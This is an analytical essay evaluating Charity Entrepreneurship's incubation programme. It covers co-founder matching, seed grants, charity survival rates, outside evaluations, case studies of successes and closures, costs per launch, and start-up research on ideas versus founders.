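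Charity Entrepreneurship (2020) explained how an earlier version of the matching worked:

1. For three weeks, participants worked on projects in constantly changing teams, in two three-hour sessions a day.
2. Every Friday, they ranked their favourite co-founders and ideas in a confidential survey.
3. CE recommended teams on the basis of these rankings.
4. Participants made the final choice of partner and idea.
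5. The founders took over the drafts that earlier teams had made for their charity and turned them into real plans.

The current programme still follows this outline. CE also uses the weekly preferences to decide who works together the following week, and it considers likely impact as well as preferences when recommending teams.

Finding a good match is hard because each participant needs a partner and an idea at the same time. Twelve people can form 66 different pairs, and with five ideas there are 330 combinations of pair and idea. If 12 people rotated evenly through 42 projects in pairs, each pair would work together about four times, or roughly 12 hours at three hours a project. In practice people spend more time with those they favour. Working together is a much better test of a match than an interview, but participants are still choosing someone to run an organization with after a few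 weeks of short, supervised tasks.

CE tries to pair people who complement each other, such as a researcher with someone who is good at operations. In 2019, four-fifths of applicants had no preferred co-founder, and the proportion stayed about the same at each stage of selection.

Some participants do not find a match. Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) usually admits 10 to 15 people, so if the autumn 2025 cohort was of normal size, between two and seven participants did not found one of the four charities. CE gives people who leave without a charity two more months of stipend, career mentoring and continued access to its network. It says it has connected nearly 100% of them to jobs, research grants or "other pathways to impact", although that last category could include almost anything. This support probably also improves the matching, because someone with two months' income can more easily turn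 down a partner they have doubts about.

### Taking on an idea from the list

Founders' accounts support the assumption that some capable people want to start a charity but lack an idea. Céline Kamsteeg, who co-founded the family planning charity Lafiya Nigeria, knew she wanted to start something new but had "no idea how to begin". Keyur Doolabh of Healthy Futures Global had never thought he could found a charity, but after eight weeks he felt confident that he would enjoy it. Marshall Thomas says that HealthLearn would not exist without the programme. CE chose these testimonials for a page advertising the programme, so they don't show how common such people are.

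Spiro published a more detailed account in 2026. Rox Heston and Habiba, now the chief executive, launched the charity through the programme in November 2023 to bring preventive tuberculosis medicine to people who live with a patient. They chose Pakistan in early 2024 and worked out a way for doctors to assess small children by video or phone during a home visit. By mid-2026 Spiro had reached more than 5,900 people. Habiba says Spiro received an early GiveWell grant largely because GiveWell was then willing to fund young charities and because the founders had picked an idea that GiveWell had independently researched and funded elsewhere. An original idea would probably not have given Spiro the same advantage with GiveWell.

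Founders who choose an idea from a list can still feel that the project is their own. In 2022, someone asked CE why it did not hire the founders and run the projects itself. A staff member answered that founders work far more effectively on their own projects than as employees, because of "the psychology of ownership". On this view, controlling the organization matters more than having thought of it. CE offered no data for this, but it fits how much Spiro's founders still had to decide.

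### The seed decision

CE used to decide on seed grants itself. In 2020 its leadership scored each proposal on more than 20 criteria, including the strength of the founding team, and awarded grants of $25,000 to $100,000. Now CE comments on a proposal and sends it to the Seed Network, a group of about 30 individual donors who decide for themselves what to fund. By October 2022 the maximum grant had risen to $200,000.

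The proposal describes how the founders will carry out the idea in the first year and how much money they need, including the salaries they set for themselves. Donors then have a week to read the proposals and question the founders. According to Ambitious Impact's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, donors receive research reports and proposals for four to eight charities twice a year and mostly spend 2 to 10 hours on a round, which is between 15 minutes and two and a half hours per proposal. Most donors give $10,000 to $200,000 a year.

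CE says that donors have funded over 80% of proposals since 2019, and elsewhere puts the figure at approximately 95%. The two figures may cover different periods or count proposals differently. On either figure, getting into the programme is far harder than getting funded at the end of it. The donors are only a partly independent check on CE's judgement, since CE chose the founders, recommended most of the ideas and helped improve the proposals before the donors saw them.

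First Embrace shows why closer reading could be worthwhile. Its launch announcement may overstate how many lives it will save, and an error of this kind would be easy to miss in two hours. The announcement projects that First Embrace will save 156 lives in the first year, at $1,536 each, with a pilot that treats 600 newborns. It says that as many as 30% of low-birth-weight babies in Nigeria may die, and that kangaroo care increases a baby's chance of survival by 33%. AIM's page for donors instead says that the care reduces deaths by around 33%. If 30% of the 600 babies would otherwise die, cutting those deaths by a third would save about 60 lives, at about $4,000 each for the same total spending. Even a 33% increase in survival would save only about 140. The founders may have counted other benefits or more babies than the announcement mentions, and the idea could still be a good one at $4,000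 a life.

The autumn 2024 cohort raised $647,000 for four charities, or about $162,000 each. The five charities launched in spring 2025 shared just over $650,000, or about $130,000 each. The four announced in December 2025 received $696,000, an average of $174,000.

A new charity is often not yet legally registered when this money arrives, so AIM arranges a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations on the new charity's behalf. American donors can then deduct their gifts, and the founders can start work before their charity is registered. AIM's main sponsor is Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland, which gives each project its own bank account. In the year to March 2025, AIM added a second sponsor, Anti Entropy, which offers more hands-on help. Sponsorship can last well beyond the launch; Spiro was still using Players Philanthropy Fund in 2026.

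CE continues to advise the founders after the grant, in weekly sessions for the first four weeks and monthly mentoring meetings after that. It also helps with hiring and administration.

### When co-founders part

Spiro's other founder has left. Habiba now runs the charity alone and lists its dependence on one person among its risks. Someone from another incubation programme asked what could have kept the other founder from leaving so soon. Habiba did not explain the departure, but described a broader change among AIM's charities. Several of the early ones kept both founders for a long time. More recently, some have done well with a single founder from the start, and in others one founder left after about two years, apparently to the organization's benefit. By then the charity was functioning, and one person could lead it with a team of managers. As Habiba understands it, AIM has adjusted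 its advice to participants to allow for this.

Other departures come from conflict or happen at a bad time. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to Strengthen Your Co-Founder Relationship* (2021) warned that conflicts and splits are more common than people assume. In the discussion of Spiro's post, someone from a coaching service that has worked with 40 or 50 charity founders wrote that almost all of them think their break-ups happened too slowly. The commenter said that in most of the break-ups that seemed preventable, the founders had kept their unhappiness to themselves until it became resentment, and that agreeable people were most at risk. The commenter added that the public rarely hears about this because criticizing a former partner is bad for a founder's career.

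Founders who seek coaching may have more trouble than most, so the coach's impression is probably too negative. Published accounts are too positive, for the reason the coach gives. The coach advises incubators to put selection and pairing first, because good partners can repair almost any other mistake, and to make it easy for an unhappy pair to separate early. A few weeks of joint projects can show whether two people work well together, but much less about whether either will speak up after a year of strain.

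Cofounders who find each other without an incubator also split up. Walker (2026) found in *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining* that 25.6% of investor-backed American companies founded by two people in 2017 had lost one of them by the fourth year. Without a similar figure for CE's pairs, we can't tell whether CE's matching produces more stable partnerships.

### Money for the second year

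A seed grant pays for roughly the first year, and the next grant is usually harder to get. In CE's illustration, a charity needs $150,000 in its first year, $250,000 in its second and $400,000 in its third. Its total for years two to five is about $2 million. The amounts soon become too large for the donors who gave the first grant, while the charity is still too young and small for most institutions. AIM calls this period the "valley of death". D-Prize, which gives new organizations seed grants of $20,000, has seen the same problem among the groups it funds.

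The gap also affects which charities CE is willing to launch. In mental health, CE had promising ideas, people who wanted to start charities based on them, and a seed network that it expected to fund the first year. But it had little confidence that anyone would fund the second year, so it helped set up a group of donors for the field. The group gave $1.8 million in the year to March 2025.

In March 2025 AIM secured a partnership worth $500,000 a year for three years to support its charities between 12 and 36 months after launch. If AIM launched nine charities a year, as its incubation programme did in the year to March 2025, and all of them survived and grew as in CE's illustration, those in their second and third years would together need about $5.9 million a year. The partnership would cover less than a tenth of that.

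AIM's charities also have other sources of funding. In the same year, donor groups that AIM runs gave $5.8 million to its charities and to others, and GiveWell gave $7.5 million to five AIM charities between April 2024 and April 2025. AIM concluded that mid-stage funding was no longer its main constraint and that it now had too few outstanding founders. If it finds enough founders to launch about 20 organizations a year, as it plans to, charities in their second and third years would need $13 million a year on the same assumptions, so the funding problem could well return.

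AIM has also considered setting up its own grantmaking team, separate from the staff who coach founders. Founders may be more open with a coach who does not decide on their next grant, and a grantmaker can be stricter with people it has not spent months helping.

Spiro needed several kinds of funder in under three years. It set out to raise $198,000 at its launch, and in 2025 GiveWell recommended $247,118 to fill that year's gap. In 2026 the United States was about to stop paying for tuberculosis contact tracing in half of Sindh province, and the provincial government invited Spiro to expand from seven districts to all 30. Spiro needed $512,000 by the end of July, sooner than large institutions could decide, so it appealed to individual donors. It had the money by 29 August, but this covered only the most urgent part of a $1.8 million gap for 2026 and 2027. Spiro hoped to raise the rest from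 institutions.

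## Do charities started this way last, and do they do good?

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) launched 23 charities between 2016 and 2022. At least ten proved durable, meaning they were still running on new funding three years after launch. Three closed. The outcome of the other ten is uncertain, though several were probably durable too.

### How many survive

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists the founders of each year's charities but doesn't show which charities have closed, so the table below also draws on funders' records, closure announcements and the charities' own reports.

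| Launched | Durable | Closed | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Charity Science Health (merged into Suvita in 2020), Fortify Health | – | – |
| 2019 | Animal Advocacy Careers, Fish Welfare Initiative, Happier Lives Institute, Suvita | – | Good Policies, one other |
| 2020 | Animal Ask, Family Empowerment Media, Giving Green, Lead Exposure Elimination Project | – | Canopie |
| 2021 | – | Healthier Hens | Centre for Alcohol Policy Solutions, High Impact Professionals, Shrimp Welfare Project, Training for Good |
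| 2022 | – | Center for Effective Aid Policy, Maternal Health Initiative | CEARCH, Kaya Guides, Vida Plena |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** | **10** |

Two of the ten passes, Family Empowerment Media and Giving Green, are inferred. Both were still operating more than three years after launch, too long to have run on a seed grant alone. Healthier Hens narrowly fails because, although it raised about three times its seed grant, it closed almost exactly three years after it started.

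So the share that became durable is between 43% (10 of 23) and 87% (20 of 23). The three undetermined charities from 2022 were all running in 2025, a few months before they would have counted as durable, and Shrimp Welfare Project and High Impact Professionals were active in 2023. If those five became durable and the other five undetermined charities did not, the share is 65%. Leaving out the undetermined cases would give ten of 13, which would probably overstate the share because a charity that closes quietly is harder to trace than one that keeps publishing results.

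CE has launched about 30 more charities since 2022: around ten in 2023, 11 in 2024 and nine in 2025. In 2024 it also ran a one-off programme that produced five organizations to raise money for effective charities. Most of these are too young for the test. At least five of the 2023 group were still running in 2025, according to Ambitious Impact's *Impact Review*, which collects updates that the charities wrote themselves.

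At least one of the charities that lasted has reviewed its own impact. Animal Ask (2025), which advises animal advocacy groups on what to campaign for, assessed its first five years and 57 major research projects. It judged that two projects had a positive impact and 17 had none. Another 14 were still under way, and the rest fell into other categories. It had spent about $820,000. One successful campaign could justify that whole sum, and few charities publish reviews this frank. But Animal Ask counts as a survivor just as Fortify Health does, so survival alone doesn't show how much good a charity has done.

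### What outsiders have concluded

By March 2025, GiveWell had funded nine of the charities, almost 20% of those launched, according to Charity Entrepreneurship. This is probably the best single piece of independent evidence for the programme. The figure understates the success rate by counting excellent animal charities as failures, since GiveWell works on global health and development. But it also overstates success, because a GiveWell grant to a young charity can be made in the hope of learning more. Charity Science Health received three such grants before GiveWell ended its support.

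Some evaluators have gone further and estimated how much good a particular charity does:

| Charity | Evaluator | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify Health | GiveWell | 9–10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers |
| Fish Welfare Initiative | Animal Charity Evaluators | Recommended in 2022; under re-evaluation in July 2024 |
| Family Empowerment Media | Founders Pledge | 26 times as cost-effective as cash transfers |
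| Lead Exposure Elimination Project | Founders Pledge | $1 to prevent one child's exposure to lead |
| Suvita | Founders Pledge | Similar to GiveWell's top charities, at scale |

Every row is an outside judgement as reported by Charity Entrepreneurship (CE). The first two come from its *Our Charities* and the others from its *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023). The three from Founders Pledge, a British charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, were also forecasts of what the charities could achieve, made before anyone could measure the results.

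Founders Pledge is not fully independent of CE either. In the year to March 2024, it gave Ambitious Impact (AIM) about £3.3 million, roughly two-thirds of AIM's income. This doesn't discredit its estimates, since an evaluator persuaded by the evidence would naturally give money, but Founders Pledge now has a stake in those estimates being right.

Outside evaluation of the programme as a whole is scarcer. In *What problem is Charity Entrepreneurship working on?*, which gives figures for 2022, Giving What We Can said it knew of no impact-focused evaluator that had assessed CE directly. EA Funds repeated this statement in *Charity Entrepreneurship Incubated Charities*, which gives figures for 2023.

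### How AIM marks its own work

In March 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that 40% of its charities matched or beat the strongest charities in their fields, 40% were in a "steady state", and 20% had closed or might close. The steady-state group includes charities that do some good, charities whose impact is not yet clear, and every new charity for its first year.

The 20% figure looks about right. Three of the 23 charities have certainly closed, and if one or two of the undetermined cases have too, the total would be about a fifth. The 40% figure for the top group is harder to accept, because it would mean about nine charities, and the table of outside judgements contains only five. The others must be in the top group because of CE's own estimates or the charities' estimates.

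When CE published the figures, one reader asked whether the measurement was circular, since the research that led CE to judge an idea highly effective would also tend to show that the resulting charity was highly effective. Joey Savoie agreed that this was a real concern and thought evaluation by groups with no reason to favour CE would address it. Another reader called the success rates "implausibly good" because most of the charities were small and young, and noted that the post also advertised the next programme.

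Savoie's defence was that charity is less competitive than business. Few charities try to do as much good as possible per dollar, so a competent newcomer can do well. Success also requires less growth. He would count a charity with a budget of $1 million as a success if it was twice as effective as GiveWell's best, while an investor would consider a company of that size too small to matter. These arguments explain why a charity incubator could have a higher success rate than a business incubator, but they don't show whether CE's is 40%.

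AIM's headline figures need more caution than its classification. It reported that its charities had reached more than 15 million people by January 2023. It reported 47 million in its 2025 accounts and later raised the figure to 75 million. Nearly all of the 15 million were radio listeners in Nigeria. A reader who worked in Uganda said he could reach a million people there with any message for $10,000. CE accepted the point and said it had used reach because the charities were too young for a better measure.

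Ambitious Impact also claimed, when recruiting for its February 2026 cohort, that many of its charities were estimated to be as much as 20 to 60 times more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities. This looks like a mistake, because the charities' own reports give multiples of about that size relative to cash transfers, which are much less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities. HealthLearn, which trains health workers online, claims to be 24 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Lafiya Nigeria cites 11 to 53 times, and Access to Medicines Initiative hopes for as much as 55 times.

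### Two successes: lead paint and family planning radio

Two founders launched the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) through the 2020 programme to persuade governments to regulate lead in paint. Lead damages children's brains, and few charities were working on the problem. LEEP secured its first policy change, in Malawi, after eight months. By March 2023 it ran programmes in ten countries and had commitments from five governments. It later expanded to 14 countries.

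LEEP estimated that the Malawi programme would reduce lead poisoning in about 215,000 children and avert the equivalent of 43,000 DALYs, or 0.2 per child. It put its overall cost at $14 per DALY, which would be about $2.80 per child at 0.2 DALYs each. Founders Pledge, an outside evaluator, made a more optimistic estimate of $1 per child, which is reassuring.

Both numbers are still forecasts that depend on whether paint makers comply and how soon Malawi would have acted without LEEP. But two newcomers did get a government to act within a year, and funders found this convincing. In December 2025, a commenter on Charity Entrepreneurship's launch announcement reported that LEEP described itself on its website as fully funded and directed most individual donors elsewhere.

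Family Empowerment Media broadcasts radio programmes about family planning in Nigeria. Its campaign in Kano state reached an estimated 5.6 million people, and contraceptive use in the region rose by 75% over roughly the same period. CE estimated that this rise meant 250,000 new users and about 200 fewer maternal deaths. If the broadcasts caused even a small part of that, they were very cost-effective.

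Contraceptive use could also have risen for other reasons, such as better supplies at clinics, and a comparison over time can't separate their effects from the radio's. Charity Entrepreneurship writes only that the pilot "correlated" with the increase. But it was careless about the size of the audience in its March 2023 update, which credited the charity with reaching 15 million listeners and then, further down the same page, described five million people reached in Kano and the capacity to reach ten million more in three other states.

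CE was impressed enough to devote its next round of research to mass media. One result was NOVAH, a charity launched in 2024 that makes radio dramas to reduce violence between partners in Rwanda. NOVAH reached an estimated 30,000 active listeners in its first year, and 90% of those it surveyed reported better relationships. It plans a more rigorous evaluation.

### Two closures: contraception after birth and broken hen bones

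In 2020, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) recommended family planning for women who have just given birth, according to Asterisk's *Why We Shut Down*. Two founders from CE's 2022 programme, neither with experience in the field, took up the idea and set up the Maternal Health Initiative in Ghana. During the pilot, CE's *Maternal Health Initiative* gave the founders' cost estimates of $166 per DALY and $4 for each woman who received good advice about contraception.

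The pilot ran in six hospitals from September to December 2023. It trained staff to offer advice either at check-ups in the first six weeks after birth or at later clinics where babies are vaccinated. The founders hoped that contraceptive use would rise by around ten percentage points. Surveys before and after the training gave these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Early check-ups** | | |
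| Women who received individual advice | 18% | 40% |
| Used modern contraception, asked at the clinic | 2% | 5% |
| Used modern contraception, asked by phone two weeks later | 0% | 22% |
| **Vaccination clinics** | | |
| Women who received individual advice | 28% | 56% |
| Used modern contraception, asked at the clinic | 15% | 14% |
| Used modern contraception, asked by phone two weeks later | 15% | 14% |

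The advice at vaccination clinics clearly had little effect. The result for early check-ups was hard to interpret because the increase from 2% to 5% could easily have been chance, and the founders did not trust the later figure of 22%, which came from calls to about 40 women.

The founders decided to close mainly because they learned, while trying to interpret the pilot, that almost all the women at the early check-ups were breastfeeding and abstaining from sex, so they were unlikely to become pregnant anyway. In surveys from 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, this protected period averaged more than 14 months. The founders then found three studies that had measured pregnancies instead of contraceptive use. Two showed no effect, and the third showed a fall of only 0.7% in pregnancies that followed too soon after a birth. Even a rise of ten percentage points in contraceptive use would probably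 not have made the programme worthwhile.

This was a flaw in the idea that better founders couldn't have fixed. CE's researchers, like most of the field, had assumed that more contraception after birth means fewer unwanted pregnancies. At least two of the three studies appeared after CE made its recommendation, but national surveys had for decades recorded how long women abstain from sex and breastfeed after giving birth. Someone looking for the argument's weakest assumption could have found it before the launch.

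The founders also criticized themselves for testing two versions of the programme when one would have been enough, and for asking too little of the government and their partners because they felt like beginners. They also thought they had spent weeks on desk research to settle questions they could have answered with $5,000 of fieldwork. They considered switching to another kind of family planning, but other charities were already doing it well and neither founder wanted to continue alone. They shut down and gave the remaining money to other organizations. One of them, Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, has since argued that more founders should do the same, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity*. At least one of their staff later founded another charity through CE.

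Healthier Hens began in October 2021 with a seed grant of $100,000, according to EA Forum's *Healthier Hens*. It aimed to reduce fractures of the keel bone, the large breastbone, among hens on cage-free farms by changing their feed. A controlled study at the University of Bern then tested the timing of calcium in the feed. The new regime led to poorer eggs and digestive problems, and it either had no effect on fractures or made them slightly worse.

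The team had meanwhile chosen Kenya as its pilot country and looked for something else to do there. It found that about 40% of hens on cage-free farms had fractures, though milder ones than in richer countries. It also estimated the value of tackling heat stress and poor access to water and feed. These options were between 27 and 256 times less cost-effective than spending more on campaigns to get hens out of cages.

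By the time it closed, Healthier Hens had spent $297,893, more than half of it on staff. It rated its direct effect on hens as "neutral to minimally positive". Its founders mainly blamed the lack of a cost-effective intervention, though a shortage of money had also made it hard to keep staff. They thought they had given too little weight to the human side of the work, including whether farmers and vets would cooperate.

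AIM again recommended reducing keel bone fractures in the research round that ended around July 2024, just as Healthier Hens was concluding that the problem "still lacks a clear pathway". AIM may have had a different approach in mind, such as better housing or breeding, which one failed feed trial does not rule out. Founders who take the idea should still ask what AIM learned from the first attempt.

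Both closures reflect well on the people involved, who stopped when the evidence no longer supported their work and publicly explained why. Founders who cared more about survival than impact might have kept their charity going, and it would then have counted as durable.

### When estimates meet results

The Maternal Health Initiative is an extreme case of a promising estimate that did not hold up. Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India with WhatsApp videos and short weekly calls, is a more ordinary one. In March 2023 its team thought it could be 45 times as cost-effective as cash transfers at improving wellbeing, and that treating one more person might eventually cost as little as $3.93.

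In 2024 treatment actually cost about $140 a person. Kaya Guides now measures its results in WELLBYs, a unit of wellbeing, and reports six per $1,000. It also says that 45 per $1,000 would be about five times as good as cash, which puts cash at about nine. Kaya Guides was therefore producing only about two-thirds as much wellbeing per dollar as giving the money away, although its description of the result as "0.7× more cost-effective" than cash sounds like a 70% improvement. It hopes to cut the cost to $25 a person by the end of 2026, which would make it about five times as cost-effective as cash, still far below 45 times.

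Vida Plena, which runs group therapy for depression in Ecuador, estimated in 2023 that at scale it could be at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It now puts its cost at $72 per WELLBY, or about 14 WELLBYs per $1,000. By Kaya Guides' benchmark for cash transfers, that is about one and a half times as cost-effective, but the two charities may calculate WELLBYs differently, so the comparison is rough.

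One forecast did hold up. In March 2023, Fish Welfare Initiative estimated that it could help 1.3 fish per dollar. By July 2024, it had raised $1.4 million and counted 2.1 million fish helped, or 1.5 fish per dollar raised. The count is the charity's own and does not measure how much the fish's lives improved.

Healthy Futures Global, which helps governments test pregnant women for syphilis, has perhaps the strongest early result among the newer health charities. Testing rose from 14% to over 96% in its Philippine pilot. A rise that large is unlikely to have happened without the pilot, and syphilis treatment is known to work, so this simple comparison is much more convincing than the one for Family Empowerment Media. The Philippine health department agreed to extend the testing nationwide.

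These cases suggest that estimates made before launch are generally most reliable when the charity is delivering something that already works and only has to show that people receive it. Estimates that assume a scale or price the charity has never come close to tend to be the least reliable.

### What a launch costs

AIM spent £3,953,275 in the year to March 2025. About half of that, £1,969,975, was grants, mostly to charities it had launched. This leaves £1,983,300 for AIM's own work, which covered several programmes besides CE. The accounts don't split these costs by programme, so the cost of a launch depends on how we share them out:

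| Who shares AIM's own costs | Launches | AIM's cost per launch |
|---|---|---|
| CE's charities only | 9 | £220,000 |
| All new charities | 14 | £142,000 |
| All new charities and companies | 25 | £79,000 |

The nine CE charities also received about $1.3 million in seed funding, or roughly £113,000 each at $1.28 to the pound. This brings the total for each charity to between £190,000 and £330,000. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, because the 11 companies came from a single 12-week course and most of AIM's research went into finding ideas for charities.

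Some launches fail, so the cost per successful charity is higher than the cost per launch. If 65% of launches produce a durable charity, each durable charity costs about £300,000 to £510,000. If one in five launches produces a charity that wins GiveWell funding, each of those costs about £1 million to £1.7 million. These estimates exclude what the founders could have earned or achieved in other jobs.

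These costs are low partly because AIM pays its staff little. No employee earned more than £60,000, and Savoie earned £34,037. AIM spent £220,000 per charity before giving out any seed money, about half of it on staff, so an incubator that paid its staff twice as much would spend about £330,000.

### How much depends on the best two

Whether this is good value depends on what would have happened otherwise. Donors could have given the same money to an established charity, and some of the new charities might have been founded without CE. The Happier Lives Institute, for example, had already started when it joined the 2019 programme.

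The following calculation uses CE's own grouping of its 23 charities, but most of the other numbers are invented. It assumes that closed charities spent about as much as Healthier Hens and that all the others spent $1 million. It measures the good each group did by how much an established top charity would need to spend to do the same amount.

| Group | Charities | Spent by each | Good done per $1 | Total good done |
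|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two | 2 | $1 million | $10 | $20 million |
| Others that match a top charity | 7 | $1 million | $1 | $7 million |
| Steady state | 9 | $1 million | $0.50 | $4.5 million |
| Closed | 5 | $0.3 million | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$19.5 million in all** | | **$31.5 million** |

If AIM's own costs were $200,000 per launch, the whole effort cost $24.1 million and did as much good as giving $31.5 million to an established charity, a net gain of $7.4 million.

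Without the best two charities, the remaining 21 did $11.5 million worth of good at a cost of $22.1 million, including AIM's costs for all 23 launches. Donors would have done $10.6 million more good by giving to the established charity. The result is the same if someone else would certainly have founded the best two anyway, since the programme then deserves no credit for them. If there was a 50% chance of that, the programme comes out $1.6 million behind. It breaks even if the chance was about 41%.

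If the best charities do $50 of good per dollar instead of $10, the programme is worth $87.4 million more than it cost. It would still be worth more than it cost if there was an 80% chance that someone else would have founded them. The case for CE therefore depends much more on whether charities like LEEP are that good than on how many of the others survive. Nobody has yet measured how good they are well enough to settle this. The evidence that LEEP is very good is fairly strong, but the evidence on exactly how good is mostly forecasts.

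The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Funders learn from failures, and founders of closed charities take their experience elsewhere. One founder of Healthier Hens now works part-time for Animal Advocacy Careers, another CE charity. Animal Advocacy Careers says it has filled 105 jobs at leading animal groups, though some of those groups would surely have hired someone good without it.

### New leaders and a higher target

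Both founders who had been running AIM have left its staff. Karolina Sarek stepped down in July 2024 and later joined the board, and Savoie announced his departure in February 2025. According to Ambitious Impact's *Announcing the new AIM CEO!* (2025), the board considered more than 100 candidates to succeed him before choosing Kagel, who had run the incubation programme for a year and a half. AIM announced a new executive team in 2026.

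At least five of the six people who served as AIM trustees in the year to March 2025 had founded a CE charity or held a senior job at AIM. AIM sees this as an advantage because they understand the work, but their closeness to the programme is another reason for AIM to commission the outside evaluation that Savoie favoured in 2023.

AIM now wants at least one "unicorn" from every cohort, meaning a charity with exceptional scale and cost-effectiveness. This is a sensible goal, given how much depends on the best charities. But with four or five charities in a cohort, at least 20% to 25% of them would have to be unicorns, and in 2023 Savoie thought that perhaps one in 25 had any significant chance of growing to that size. AIM admits that it does not fully understand what causes such success, and is investing in ways to find out.

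## Does research on start-ups favour the idea or the founders?

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) screens both its ideas and its founders, so its record can't show which of them makes a charity succeed. Researchers have studied the question in companies, which are far more numerous and leave better records, and the findings are mixed. A company that is doing well can usually replace its founders more easily than its idea, but young companies suffer badly when they lose a founder without warning.

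### The horse and the jockey

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, sometimes call the business "the horse" and the managers "the jockey", and argue about which to bet on. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 companies funded by venture capital from an early business plan through their stock market listing to an annual report about three years later. At the time of the plan, the median company was 23 months old and had no revenue.

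| | At listing | About three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives who already had the job at the time of the plan | 72% | 44% |
| Other top executives who were already top executives then | about 50% | about 25% |

Only one of the 50 companies changed its core business, though many broadened or narrowed what they sold. Kaplan and colleagues then checked all the non-financial start-ups that listed in 2004 and found that 7.5% had changed their business. They concluded that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business than to the managers, because bad managers are easier to replace than a bad idea.

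This is encouraging for idea-first incubators, but every company in both samples had succeeded well enough to go public. If 2% of all start-ups change their business after their first two years, and changing has no effect on success, then about 2% of the successful ones will have changed too. To learn whether sticking to an idea helps, we would need to know how many of the failed start-ups stuck to theirs. Kaplan and colleagues also conceded that all the failed companies might have replaced their managers while only half the successful ones did, which would mean that a good team at the start matters as well, but they thought this unlikely.

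The study's data also begin when the companies were nearly two years old, so a founder who had dropped one idea and found a better one in the first year would count as stable. Among the few 2004 companies that changed their business, the median change came seven years before listing. CE gives founders an idea on the first day, so most of their changes would come before the period the study covers.

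### What investors look at first

Early investors seem to care a lot about founders. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) reports an experiment on AngelList, a website that introduces start-ups to investors. AngelList regularly emailed investors about promising companies. Each email described the idea, and also mentioned the founders' backgrounds, early sales or users, and existing investors if AngelList considered these impressive enough. For eight weeks in 2013, the researchers randomly left out some of this information. They sent about 17,000 emails about 21 start-ups to nearly 4,500 investors, and recorded who clicked to learn more.

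Investors clicked in 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the founders raised this rate by 2.2 percentage points. Information about sales or users raised it by 1.6 points and information about existing investors by 1.0, but either of these increases could have been due to chance. The difference between 2.2 and 1.6 is small, so the average result is weak evidence that investors care more about the team than about sales. The differences among investors are more persuasive, since experienced investors responded only to information about the team, while those who had never invested before responded to all three kinds.

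These findings don't show whether founders matter more than ideas. Every email described the idea, so the researchers never varied that information, and Bernstein and colleagues caution that their result does not make the idea irrelevant. They also measured interest in a company, not its success. AngelList counted a team as impressive if its founders had attended a university like Stanford or worked at a company like Google, whereas CE says it doesn't look for a particular degree or career.

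Investors might like a strong team only because talented people have other options, so their choice of an idea suggests that it is good. Bernstein gave Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Investors who knew the start-up's field could judge the idea for themselves, yet they responded to the team as strongly as other investors did. Presumably they also thought the founders' ability to carry out the idea mattered.

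The signal is probably weaker at CE, where founders choose from a short list within a few weeks. It may still be useful when founders keep refusing an idea, as five cohorts did with salt reduction.

### What happens when founders go

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) studied 11,929 venture-backed American companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% had replaced at least one founder. These companies did worse than the others, but that could be because investors replace founders when a company is already in trouble.

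To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. Investors replace fewer founders when a state enforces these agreements more strictly, because fewer experienced executives are free to take over a start-up, and they replace more when enforcement is relaxed. Fourteen states changed their rules at different times, for reasons that were presumably unrelated to how any particular start-up was doing. Comparing companies affected by these changes reversed the earlier result, showing that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. Replacement helped more when the founder had held a top job, and when the founder then left the company altogether.

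The method works only if the law affects start-ups solely through the replacement of founders. A company in a state that relaxes its rules may also find it easier to hire good engineers, and the estimated effect of a new chief executive would then include some of the effect of those engineers. Even so, this is considerably better evidence than a simple comparison of companies that did and did not replace a founder.

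Other researchers have found that losing a founder does serious damage. Becker and Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied what happened to start-ups after the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs, since a founder's death usually has little to do with the quality of the business idea. Sales fell by about 60% on average, and growth and profits fell and stayed down. Among small start-ups the damage came mostly through closures, while larger ones survived but grew less. Becker and Hvide attribute the decline more to the loss of the entrepreneur's own qualities than to the disruption of changing leaders. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, found that young British companies also did worse after a senior manager left.

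These findings are compatible. Investors choose which founders to replace and when, and can look for a successor first, whereas a founder's death leaves no time to prepare and can happen to good founders as well as bad ones. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, a study of 4,172 Danish start-ups, Chen (2021) offers an explanation that fits both findings: replacement is most likely when the founder's ability and the quality of the business don't match. A weak business may end up with a weaker manager and fail, while a strong one outgrows its founder and hires someone better. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

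An incubator therefore can't treat founders as interchangeable just because it supplied the idea. It could reasonably plan for a different leader later, once the organization works and someone has had time to find a good successor.

### Help or selection?

Graduates of a good programme may do well because it helped them or because it picked people who would have done well anyway. Comparing them with all rejected applicants mixes these two effects, so it is much more informative to compare them with applicants who only just missed getting in.

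Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme's graduates go on to raise $300,000 on average, rejected applicants raise $100,000, and those who almost got in raise $220,000. Of the $200,000 gap between graduates and rejected applicants, at least $120,000 comes from selection and at most $80,000 from the programme's help. The help accounts for less than $80,000 if the selectors were right to prefer the companies they accepted.

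In *Do Accelerators Work?*, Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) compared participants in four cohorts at leading American accelerators with companies that had almost been accepted. In three of the four cohorts, participants raised between 47% and 171% more money over the next two to three years. Some accelerators, though, had no effect or made some outcomes worse. The researchers also found signs of selection, and participants put in more effort, for example by quitting other jobs.

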